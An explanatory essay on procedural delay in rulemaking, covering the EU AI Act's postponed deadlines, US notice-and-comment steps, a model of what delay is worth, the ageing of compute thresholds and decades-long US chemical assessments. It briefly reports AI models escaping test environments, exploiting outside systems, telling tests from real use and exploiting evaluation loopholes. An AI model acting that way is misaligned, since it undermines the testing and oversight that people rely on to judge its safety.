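# Procedural delay as a strategy in AI rulemaking and codes of practice

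## What procedural delay is and where time enters the making of a rule

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses. Its original timetable, in *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), set two dates for the duties on systems it calls "high-risk". Duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit were to begin on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into regulated products such as toys or medical devices were to begin in August 2027. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, an amending law entered into force, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whose short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

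Procedural delay is time added to the making, application or enforcement of a rule through the steps of the procedure itself, whether or not anyone intended it. A complex law needs detailed requirements, which public bodies produce in stages: drafts, consultations, reviews, technical standards and dates of effect. Each stage takes time, and someone can usually prolong it.

Making a rule necessarily takes some time. Officials have to gather evidence, hear from the people the rule will affect, weigh their interests and find wording that will survive a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's in-house research body, accepts in *Agency Delay* that "some delay is necessary for reasoned decisionmaking." Time is also lost when an office has too few staff or more urgent work, when managers run it badly, or when the parties cannot agree. Sometimes a person or organisation deliberately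 lengthens a step because waiting helps them. The Research Service lists capture by special interests among the causes of delay, and US courts look for bad faith when a plaintiff asks them to hurry an agency.

The same months can be all of these at once. The official reasons for the 2026 postponement were late technical standards and late national authorities, which is lost time. But a year earlier, Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reported that Google, Meta, the French AI company Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several EU governments were already asking for a delay. The late preparations and these requests may both have contributed to the postponement.

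### The US procedure

Rulemaking is how a public body turns a general law into detailed binding requirements. In the United States it begins with a statute in which Congress assigns a subject to a federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The wording of the statute affects the timing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress sets no deadline for the vast majority of regulations, and the agency then only has to act within "a reasonable time". If the statute says that the agency "may" regulate, courts will not make it start. For example, because the law said only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that the fisheries service had failed to protect river herring and shad.

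Next the agency drafts a proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the default sequence, set by the Administrative Procedure Act and presidential orders. If the rule is "significant", for instance because its economic effect is likely to be at least $100 million, the agency must send the draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publishing it. OIRA checks the draft against the president's policy and circulates it to other departments, whose heads can object in writing. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) says this review generally takes about 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension, though some reviews run longer. Outside groups can also meet the reviewers. Dudley, in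 a guide for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, says these meetings are generally limited to half an hour, and that officials may ask questions but won't share anything about the draft. The president's staff, other departments and lobbyists therefore all have a chance to slow a rule before the public has read it.

In the next stage, notice and comment, the agency publishes the proposal, takes comments from anyone, and answers them before issuing the final rule. The agency chooses the length of the comment period, usually 30 to 90 days, but commenters determine much of what follows because courts require the agency to answer every "significant" comment. One appeals court defined these as comments that raise relevant points and would, if adopted, require a change in the rule.

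An agency that fails to answer a comment can have its rule suspended. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule while litigation continued because EPA had probably failed to answer concerns about what would happen if the rule applied to only some states. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the comments were likely too vague to merit a response. Harvard EELP warns that the decision, if other courts treat it as a precedent, makes the duty to respond more demanding. Agency lawyers will therefore answer every comment at length. Under a second doctrine, the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that changes course because of comments may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

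A significant final rule returns to OIRA for another review of up to 90 days. After publication, at least 30 days must pass before it takes effect, or 60 for a "major" rule, and the agency can still delay or withdraw it during that wait (*Federal Register / Rulemaking / Unified Agenda*, 2012). Congress has 60 days to review a major rule. If it passes a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule has no effect and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on finishing or applying a rule. People harmed by the rule can sue, and if a court finds that it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or was made through a faulty procedure, the court may strike it down and the agency may have to start again.

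The steps that have a usual length are two White House reviews of 90 days each, a comment period of 30 to 90 days, and a final wait of 30 or 60 days. Together they take 240 to 330 days. The Congressional Research Service puts the average rulemaking at one to two years. Reviews that overrun account for some of the difference, but much of it must come from drafting, economic analysis, and reading and answering comments. Delay is hardest to see in this work because it has no official due dates.

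Agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause". Courts have accepted this in emergencies, such as when an agency paid telecommunications subsidies to Puerto Rico after a hurricane, but they read the exception narrowly.

### The EU procedure

The AI Act reverses the American order by setting the duty and its date first and the detail later. It is a regulation, an EU law that binds people and companies in every member state without further national legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then negotiated the text, and either could have prolonged the talks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its terms are general. For example, a company with a very capable model must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but the Act leaves most of the detail on how to do so to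 later documents.

One of these is the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways for providers to meet their legal duties. The most relevant code here is for providers of general-purpose AI models (those usable for many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots). *Article 56* of the Act required it by 2 May 2025, but its drafters didn't finish until 10 July. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, signing gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, because enforcement then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

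Several parties can lengthen this step. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models, manages the timetable. Independent experts write the text, and more than 1,400 participants could ask for changes. Model providers have particular influence because a voluntary code is of little use if few of them sign it. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Act allowed the Commission to issue common rules of its own but did not require it to.

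Technical standards carry more legal force than codes of practice. Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), firms that follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, are presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. An authority that thinks such a firm is breaking the law has to overcome that presumption, which a code of practice does not provide. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request, in committees that work by consensus. The Commission can therefore cause delay by asking late, and committee members can cause it, deliberately or not, by withholding agreement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its author updated in October 2026, records a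 first request for high-risk standards in May 2023, two missed deadlines and one published standard. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Guidelines explain how the European Commission interprets the law, and it can publish them without anyone else's approval. They help determine who the rule applies to. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI cover when a model counts as general-purpose, when it poses systemic risk and who counts as its provider. If they come late, a company may not know whether it has any duties.

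The last two dates in the sequence are the application date, when a duty becomes legally binding, and the enforcement date, often later, when the authority may begin to punish breaches. For general-purpose models, the application date was 2 August 2025 and the enforcement date was 2 August 2026. The time between such dates is a grace period, a term that also covers exemptions for products already on the market. Models on sale before August 2025, for example, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would not reproach signatories of the code that had yet to carry out all their commitments. It can now demand information, order a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still calls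 technical dialogue with companies "a first tool of choice", so the authority keeps some control over the timing even after the enforcement date.

Parliament and the Council can move either date by amending the law, if the Commission proposes the amendment. National governments have a less visible influence. They had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and their lateness became one of the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

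How visible a delay is depends on the order of the steps. When an American agency is slow to finish a rule, things usually stay as they were, and no one has to announce a delay. In the EU, the law already sets a date, so someone must openly change it. But people who want the date moved can cite a late document as a reason. When the companies and governments in the Reuters report asked for a delay in July 2025, they argued in part that the code of practice did not yet exist.

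### Who may want a delay

Firms that face new duties are probably the most likely to gain from delay, since they avoid compliance costs while it lasts. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) summarise the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that companies with concentrated stakes have stronger incentives to influence rulemaking than consumers, whose individual stakes are small. But firms do not always gain, because long waits create uncertainty and hamper planning, and a company that has already paid to comply may want its competitors to bear the same costs on time.

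Agencies can have their own reasons to delay. A hurried rule is easier to overturn in court, and a contentious one takes staff away from other work. Governments may want to spare domestic industry, or may not have set up the offices that a law requires. A new US administration has a further motive, since it inherits unfinished rules from its opponents and can leave them unfinished.

Interest groups on opposite sides of a rule can use the same procedure at different times. In the United States, an agency that wants to repeal a rule must generally repeat the steps that created it. An environmental group that spent years complaining about the slowness of notice and comment may be grateful for it when a later administration tries to repeal the rule.

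Who benefits from delay depends on what the law allows while a decision is pending. If a company may sell a product until a rule restricts it, the seller gains from delay. If the product needs a permit first, delay acts as a temporary ban, so campaigners who want to slow a technology have reason to ask for another study or round of consultation. Companies may sell most AI models and systems until a rule restricts them, so the AI companies that asked Brussels for a delay, as several EU governments also did, could expect to keep selling in the meantime.

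### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal institutions change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars call the pacing problem. Carvão and colleagues trace the idea to work by Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses. The AI Act is a current example. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers wrote it before the spread of AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. On their reading, the Act rests on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that one can tell which company is responsible for what. Agents make each assumption less reliable. Procedural delay widens this kind of gap but does not create it, and a faster procedure would not always have closed it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose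 models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a faster procedure might have produced an Act with no rules for them.

In 1980 David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, governments can still steer it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Supporters of delay can cite the dilemma because early rules are written with little knowledge, and opponents can cite it because late rules are weak. Waiting gives governments time to learn but reduces their control, so it is a poor choice if nobody uses the time to learn. Postponing the European Union's high-risk duties, for example, leaves more systems outside them, because the amending regulation exempts most high-risk systems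 already on the market when the duties begin, as long as their design does not change significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale under the old conditions, whatever regulators have learned about such systems by then.

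## What a delay is worth and how rules age while they wait

Suppose a rule starts T months late. A firm that the rule would have bound gains roughly

V = T·b + q·W − L

where b is the monthly benefit of operating without the rule, q is the added chance that later politics weakens it, W is the value of that weakening to the firm, and L is the cost of seeking the delay.

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells hiring software, and complying with a new rule would cost it €2 million a month. Lawmakers postpone the rule by 16 months, as the EU did for hiring and credit systems, which saves the company €32 million. The extra time also makes lawmakers ten percentage points more likely to drop duties that would cost the company €60 million, which adds €6 million in expected savings. The company spent €3 million on lobbying, so its expected net gain is €35 million.

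That calculation assumes that the lobbying works. If it works with probability p, the expected gain is p·(T·b + q·W) − L, and the company in this example breaks even when p is about 8%. Lobbying for a delay can therefore make sense even when it will probably fail. A trade association reduces each member's cost by splitting the bill, but firms outside the association get the same delay without paying, so some may leave the lobbying to others.

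Each month of delay is worth less to a company when most of its compliance cost is one-time, because it still has to pay that cost when the rule begins. At 6% interest, a company that must build a €20 million testing system saves about €1.5 million by waiting 16 months. But it keeps everything it saves on compliance salaries and yearly audits during the delay, along with any income from practices that the rule would forbid. Delay is therefore worth most to firms whose ordinary business the rule would restrict.

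The EU's exemption for systems already on the market can extend the delay well beyond the official postponement. If customers keep using an exempt hiring system for five years, its maker avoids the duties on it for about that long. Companies therefore have a reason to release products just before a deadline.

The political term, q·W, is harder to estimate and can turn negative. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, years before any company would have had to comply. A year later, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, the politics had changed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading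 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for compulsory independent testing at every stage of development and use, and for a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These are only recommendations, but a company that expects the politics to change in this way may do better with a mild rule now than with a stricter one later.

### The regulator's side

Waiting lets a regulator learn which harms are real and which requirements reduce them. Meanwhile, the harm that the rule would have prevented continues. Let h be that harm per month minus the monthly cost of compliance, and let I be the value of what the regulator learns. Waiting T months is worthwhile if I is greater than T·h.

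To use invented figures again, suppose a rule written today has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, a bad rule would cost society €300 million, and 16 months of study would prevent the mistake. The information from the study is worth €60 million. If the rule would prevent €3 million of net harm a month, waiting costs €48 million and is the better choice. If it would prevent €5 million a month, waiting costs €80 million and the regulator should act now.

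A regulator usually learns most in the early months of study, while the harm keeps adding up, so further delay eventually becomes a loss for it. The firm, however, gains from every additional month as long as b is positive. The two can therefore sincerely agree that a rule needs six more months of work and still disagree about whether to delay it another ten months after that.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report recommends no particular policy, but one of its findings weakens the case for simply waiting. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit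 loopholes in evaluations, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. A regulator that waits 16 months could therefore know less about the newest models than it had known about their predecessors.

Whether regulators learn anything by waiting also depends on whether someone collects the information. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) separates the time before an effect becomes reliably visible from the time institutions then take to respond. It counts only substantive responses, such as a change in an enforceable duty or the start of a formal review, not public statements or preliminary consultations. The paper is about robots, for which the usual statistics give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers but not the tasks the robots have taken over. A regulator would learn little by postponing a rule about those tasks unless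 someone began to collect the missing figures.

A government can also adopt a light rule whose main purpose is to produce evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as this kind of rule. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The state learns more while it considers stricter rules, but any harm the light rule fails to prevent continues.

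### What the law allows in the meantime

So far the company could sell its product while the rule was pending. If it needs approval first, b becomes negative. If the product would earn €4 million a month, another invented figure, a 16-month wait for approval costs its maker €64 million, and the maker will pay to speed up the procedure. Competitors already on the market gain from the wait because it keeps a rival out.

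The default also affects how quickly evidence reaches the authority. The seller usually knows the most about a product, but if it can sell freely, it has little reason to hand over data that might justify a restriction. If it needs approval first, as makers of new chemicals do in the United States, it loses sales for every month the data is missing. But a slow or understaffed authority then keeps useful products off the market, and the people who would have benefited from them may never know.

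Lawmakers can also decide in advance what happens if an agency misses its deadline. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to set new criteria for which models the law covered. If the agency adopted no regulation before 1 January 2027, the existing definition would have stayed in force until it did. Stalling the agency would have left no gap in the law's coverage, but it would have preserved a 2024 definition that relied on computing power, and such definitions can become much less effective within a few years.

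### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule covers a model. Under the AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

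Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training computation, F:

C = k·log F + a

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and a measures the quality of the training methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, a rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

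Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission could enforce the general-purpose rules from August 2026, 32 months later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 6^(32/12), or about 120, over that time. A capability that took 10^25 operations at the time of the agreement would take about 8 × 10^22 when enforcement began. That is below the 10^23 operations that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

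By the same estimate, a model that used exactly 10^25 operations, and so did not cross the line, would score about 0.8 points higher on the scale in August 2026 than in December 2023. For comparison, OpenAI's later reasoning model o1, on the high setting, scores about 0.7 points higher than its GPT-4 of March 2023.

For the 16 months by which the EU postponed its duties on hiring and credit systems, the factor is about 11. Those duties depend on a system's purpose, so a system can't escape them by needing less computation. The postponement still matters because the systems on sale when the duties begin will be more capable than the ones lawmakers knew. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that pace continued, capability would rise by about one and a third times that gap in 16 months.

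The factor of 120 is much less certain than it looks, because any error in the yearly rate compounds. The table applies several of Ho and colleagues' estimates to both periods.

| Yearly gain | Basis of the estimate | Factor over 16 months | Factor over 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | LLaMA 2 models | 6 | 40 |
| 5× | First LLaMA models | 9 | 73 |
| 6× | Average of the three families | 11 | 119 |
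| 9× | Models with the best methods of their time, whatever their size | 19 | 350 |
| 20× | LLaMA 3.1 models | 54 | 2,900 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. Over 32 months, a fiftyfold yearly gain would compound to about 34,000-fold.

The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally in training runs of every size. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many of them help far more in large runs. Davidson's example, with made-up numbers, is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements behave like this, they become less useful as developers move to smaller runs, and the true factor is below 120.

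Other considerations point to a higher one. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output and can reach a given capability with less computation of their own. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best score on the organisation's capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, early in the 32 months. But that growth partly reflects larger training runs, so methods did not necessarily improve twice as fast. The evidence for the acceleration is also imperfect. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting such changes on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

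Larger training runs counteract the ageing of a fixed computation threshold, because more models cross it each year as developers spend more on computation. Some of those models are no longer among the best. The rule may then bind a company that uses computation wastefully and miss a more capable model from an efficient competitor. By the time enforcement starts, an authority could have more companies to supervise than lawmakers expected and still have no power over some of the models lawmakers were worried about.

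### The 10^26 threshold in American law

The United States has mostly used a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above it, though no publicly known model had then used that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York still use 10^26 to define the most advanced models in their laws. Both states and Illinois have enacted transparency and safety laws for such models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A sixfold gain each year compounds to a factor of about 250 over the roughly 37 months from the executive order to December 2026.

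Many leading models now fall below this threshold. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The comparison with SB 53 is fair because the California law also counts later training. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

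Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" under SB 53, with duties as a company, if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the law also requires a report with the release of each new frontier model, and a model below the threshold needs none, however capable it is. The California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Kaplan's figures suggest that this concession was larger than it may have seemed in 2025. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, and the Commission can update it.

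Outsiders cannot easily check which models a threshold covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A journalist or competitor relying on those estimates could therefore have thought that SB 53 covered models that were exempt.

A training threshold also doesn't cover the computation a model uses after its release. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and has brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A company can therefore make a model already on sale more capable by letting it work longer on each question, without bringing it any closer to the threshold. But Bengio and colleagues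 also found that larger training runs still improve models, and Kaplan considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Some developers have begun to discuss measures other than a count of operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better methods in the first stage lower the loss, so these limits would account for progress that the count misses. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, so a company could keep improving a model that way without approaching the limit.

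## How US chemical and workplace rules came to take decades

American chemical regulation has a much longer record of delay than AI regulation. The main law, the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), let companies keep selling about 62,000 chemicals already in use without testing them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only after showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk". According to *The Delay Game* (Sass and Rosenberg, 2011), a report for the environmental campaign group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the EPA had by 2011 required tests on about 300 of these chemicals and taken limited action against five.

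Before the EPA can write a rule on a chemical, it needs an estimate of how dangerous the chemical is. A small EPA programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), supplies many of these estimates. Its staff review the published studies and calculate how much of a substance people can take in without appreciable harm. IRIS assessments are not legally binding, but federal and state officials use them to set limits for air, water and contaminated land. Anyone who keeps an assessment in draft can therefore delay several rules. When Sass and Rosenberg wrote, the law set no enforceable deadline for finishing an assessment and no provisional limit on exposure in the meantime.

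### Assessments that reopened again and again

Sass and Rosenberg describe a cycle of seven steps. Industry attacks the EPA's draft assessment, then stalls the final version by submitting volumes of data, calling for another scientific review, or seeking help from Congress or the White House. Companies sponsor new studies and a meeting to discuss them. The EPA then has to review the studies and redraft its assessment, and industry attacks the new draft. The EPA's IRIS staff estimated that an assessment should normally take two years.

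In 1998 the EPA began updating its assessment of formaldehyde, a chemical in the glues used in plywood and particleboard. Three years later an industry research institute produced a mathematical model whose estimate of the cancer risk was thousands of times lower than the EPA's. The model covered only cancers of the nose and nasal cavity. In 2003 the National Cancer Institute reported an association between formaldehyde and leukaemia in a study of 26,000 workers. Formaldehyde producers and users formed the Formaldehyde Council, and scientists it sponsored reanalysed the government's findings and disputed the link. In 2004, at the council's request, Senator James Inhofe demanded that the EPA wait for industry data, and the agency agreed.

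While the assessment was unfinished, the EPA's air office adopted the industry's lower figures. It used them in a rule that exempted dozens of plywood plants from pollution controls, which a federal court overturned in 2007. The delay therefore left an old estimate in place and also let officials use a weaker one.

In 2009 another senator, David Vitter, blocked the confirmation of the official who was to oversee IRIS until the EPA agreed to send its formaldehyde draft to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The EPA published the draft, which estimated the cancer risk at about five times the 1991 figure, in June 2010. In April 2011 the Academies' reviewers agreed that formaldehyde causes cancer, but they asked the EPA to explain its reasoning more clearly and urged it to finish soon.

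The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that lobbyists then used the reviewers' criticisms to get instructions inserted in a document attached to a spending bill. Under these instructions, the EPA was to apply the Academies' recommendations to ongoing and new assessments, which delayed all 47 then in progress. A former EPA official told the newsroom that such instructions are only advisory, but the agency followed them. Jonathan Samet, who had chaired the review panel, defended its proposed system for scoring studies as good scientific practice. He added that the panel had clearly said no assessment should stop or slow greatly while the EPA changed its methods.

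The EPA's efforts to improve the programme also took time. In 2012 Kenneth Olden took charge of the EPA centre that runs IRIS, and he introduced public meetings every two months. Industry paid 85% of the speakers, by the Center for Public Integrity's count. Olden defended putting quality over quantity, and the programme published four assessments in his first two and a half years.

The National Academies record that the EPA began a revised draft of its formaldehyde assessment in 2012 and completed it in 2017. According to the chronology in EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde-Inhalation* (2022), the agency suspended the work in June 2018 and resumed it in March 2021. It published the final assessment in August 2024, 26 years after the update began. The agency found that inhaled formaldehyde can cause myeloid leukaemia and two cancers of the nose and upper throat, according to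 a summary by the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024). The 2010 draft had already linked the chemical to nasal cancer and leukaemia, so the next 14 years did not overturn the main finding, though they may have improved the calculations and the explanation.

The industry says the science was wrong and the EPA would not correct it. The American Chemistry Council (2024), the main chemical trade association, said the final assessment did not reflect the best available science or fundamental criticism from several peer reviews. It had earlier told the Center for Public Integrity that the low levels of formaldehyde normally found in homes and workplaces pose no increased health risk. The Academies' criticism of the 2010 draft partly supports the industry's account. But a week after that review, the council asked the EPA to send the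 Academies every other IRIS draft then pending or due by the end of 2012. Each review cost about $750,000, and the reviewers had not recommended delaying even the formaldehyde assessment.

The dispute continued after the assessment was finished. The EPA issued a separate risk evaluation of formaldehyde under TSCA in December 2024, just before a change of administration, and a year later it published a draft revision of the inhalation figures. EPA (2025) said the changes followed peer reviewers' advice and so needed no further peer review. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that the changes closely matched arguments the trade association had made in May 2024 (UCSF PRHE, *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands*, 2025). California's health hazard office, OEHHA (2026), objected that the revision was not based on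 new science. Comments closed on 2 February 2026, and the National Law Review later wrote that the draft was still under consideration and, if adopted, would probably lead to a more lenient evaluation. A company that prolongs a procedure past an election may then deal with a more sympathetic agency.

The Defense Department opposed a stricter assessment of trichloroethylene (TCE), a solvent for degreasing metal. It and the Energy Department were responsible for about 1,400 sites contaminated with TCE, and a stricter assessment would have made cleaning them more expensive. The EPA began updating its assessment in 1989 and published a draft in 2001 that rated TCE five to 65 times more toxic than earlier estimates. In 2002 its scientific advisers recommended finishing the draft after minor revisions. The Defense Department's objections were one reason the assessment remained a draft, and the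 Air Force cited both the objections and the draft status when it told Colorado officials not to apply the new figures at one of its bases.

The Pentagon then insisted on a consultation with the National Academies' research council, which took two more years. In its 2006 report, the council urged the EPA to finish the assessment using the data it had. The agency produced another draft in 2009 and completed the assessment on 28 September 2011, after 22 years.

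TCE's defenders faced a harsher assessment after the delay. In 2001 the EPA had called the solvent "highly likely" to cause cancer, and in 2009 it classified TCE as carcinogenic to humans. One of the studies behind the stronger wording received money from European solvent makers and found that exposed workers had twice the usual risk of kidney cancer. But polluters had gained years without the stricter clean-up standards, so the delay may have saved them more than it cost.

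The EPA itself made possible much of the delay on styrene, an ingredient of many plastics. In 1998 it accepted the industry's offer to write the first draft of a new assessment. A trade association took five years to deliver the draft, and the EPA found it too poor to use. An EPA manager said the arrangement had saved no staff time and had created concerns about conflicts of interest, and the agency stopped using industry first drafts. By 2011 the EPA still had no draft of its own, and the public database still had an assessment last revised in 1993, with no estimate of the cancer risk.

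Sass and Rosenberg were campaigning to reform the law, and the three cases they chose cannot show how often companies behave this way. Their account of motives is open to dispute. But others could check much of their evidence, such as a senator's hold, a letter from the Air Force and a rejected draft. They also cite a 2008 report in which Congress's auditors said Senator Inhofe's interference contributed to the formaldehyde delay.

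### A list that stayed at the White House

A draft rule can stall at the White House with much less effort than opponents need to keep an assessment open, which takes studies and reviewers. On 12 May 2010 OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, received the EPA's proposed list of "chemicals of concern". The list named bisphenol A, a group of eight phthalates and certain flame retardants, all common in consumer goods. TSCA expressly allowed such a list, though the EPA had never made one before.

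The list would have warned the public and helped the EPA obtain more information, without restricting the production or use of any chemical. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), another environmental group, noted in *Why is OMB blocking EPA from using even its limited authority* (2010) that the proposal was classed as "not economically significant". The US Chamber of Commerce, however, told OIRA that naming the chemicals would amount to "blacklisting" and could disrupt markets and lead to lawsuits.

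OIRA held eight meetings about the list. OMB's *Meeting Record* (2010) for 1 July shows that its staff met representatives of Dow, the plastics maker SABIC and the American Chemistry Council, with officials from the EPA and the Small Business Administration present. The Center for Public Integrity counted six meetings with companies and industry groups, one with health and environmental groups and one with the staff of two Democratic senators. The Center for Progressive Reform's *EPA’s Proposed Chemicals of Concern List Under OIRA Review for Two Years* counts seven with industry. ExxonMobil argued that two of its chemicals did not belong on the list. The American Chemistry Council complained that the EPA had no consistent, transparent criteria for choosing chemicals, and welcomed the time officials were taking.

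The review overran its 90-day limit. A spokeswoman for OIRA's parent office would not discuss the list but said that reviews often run longer when a proposal needs more analysis. NRDC's *White House Sides with Chemical Industry, Yanks EPA Public Health Efforts* (2013) reports that the EPA withdrew the list on 6 September 2013. It had been under review for 1,213 days, more than thirteen times the limit. The EPA also withdrew a rule that would have made more safety studies public, after 619 days of review.

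An EPA spokesman told HuffPost that the two rules were "no longer necessary" because of other work the agency had begun. Denison, in *Stymied at every turn*, presumed instead that the EPA had realised OIRA would never release them. OIRA did not publish its reasons, so the meetings show who had access but do not prove that lobbying caused the stall. Because the EPA never formally proposed the list, supporters had no public comment period to answer the companies' arguments, and courts had no final rule to review.

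### The burden of proof in court

A finished rule can still fail in court. The EPA spent about ten years preparing its first asbestos ban, which it issued in 1989. Asbestos was already well known to cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. But in 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

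The case depended largely on a requirement in TSCA, the 1976 law, that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The court read this to mean that the EPA had to start with milder measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, estimate the costs and benefits of each, and show why they would not be enough before moving to a stricter one. The EPA could not compare a ban only with doing nothing. The judges also expected it to consider whether substitutes for asbestos might themselves cause harm.

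For a material with many uses, this could require a separate analysis of each combination of a use and a possible restriction, and opponents could challenge each analysis. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under the same provision before Congress amended the law in 2016. The amendment removed the "least burdensome" test. As SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Seeks Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memo* (2025) explains, the EPA now decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. It considers cost when it chooses the restrictions.

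In March 2024 the EPA used its revised powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial type of asbestos. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) lists these uses as filters for making chlorine, several kinds of gaskets, brake blocks for oilfield equipment and replacement brakes for vehicles. The EPA gave companies between several months and several years to phase them out. The second ban came 35 years after the first, and by then American industry used far less asbestos.

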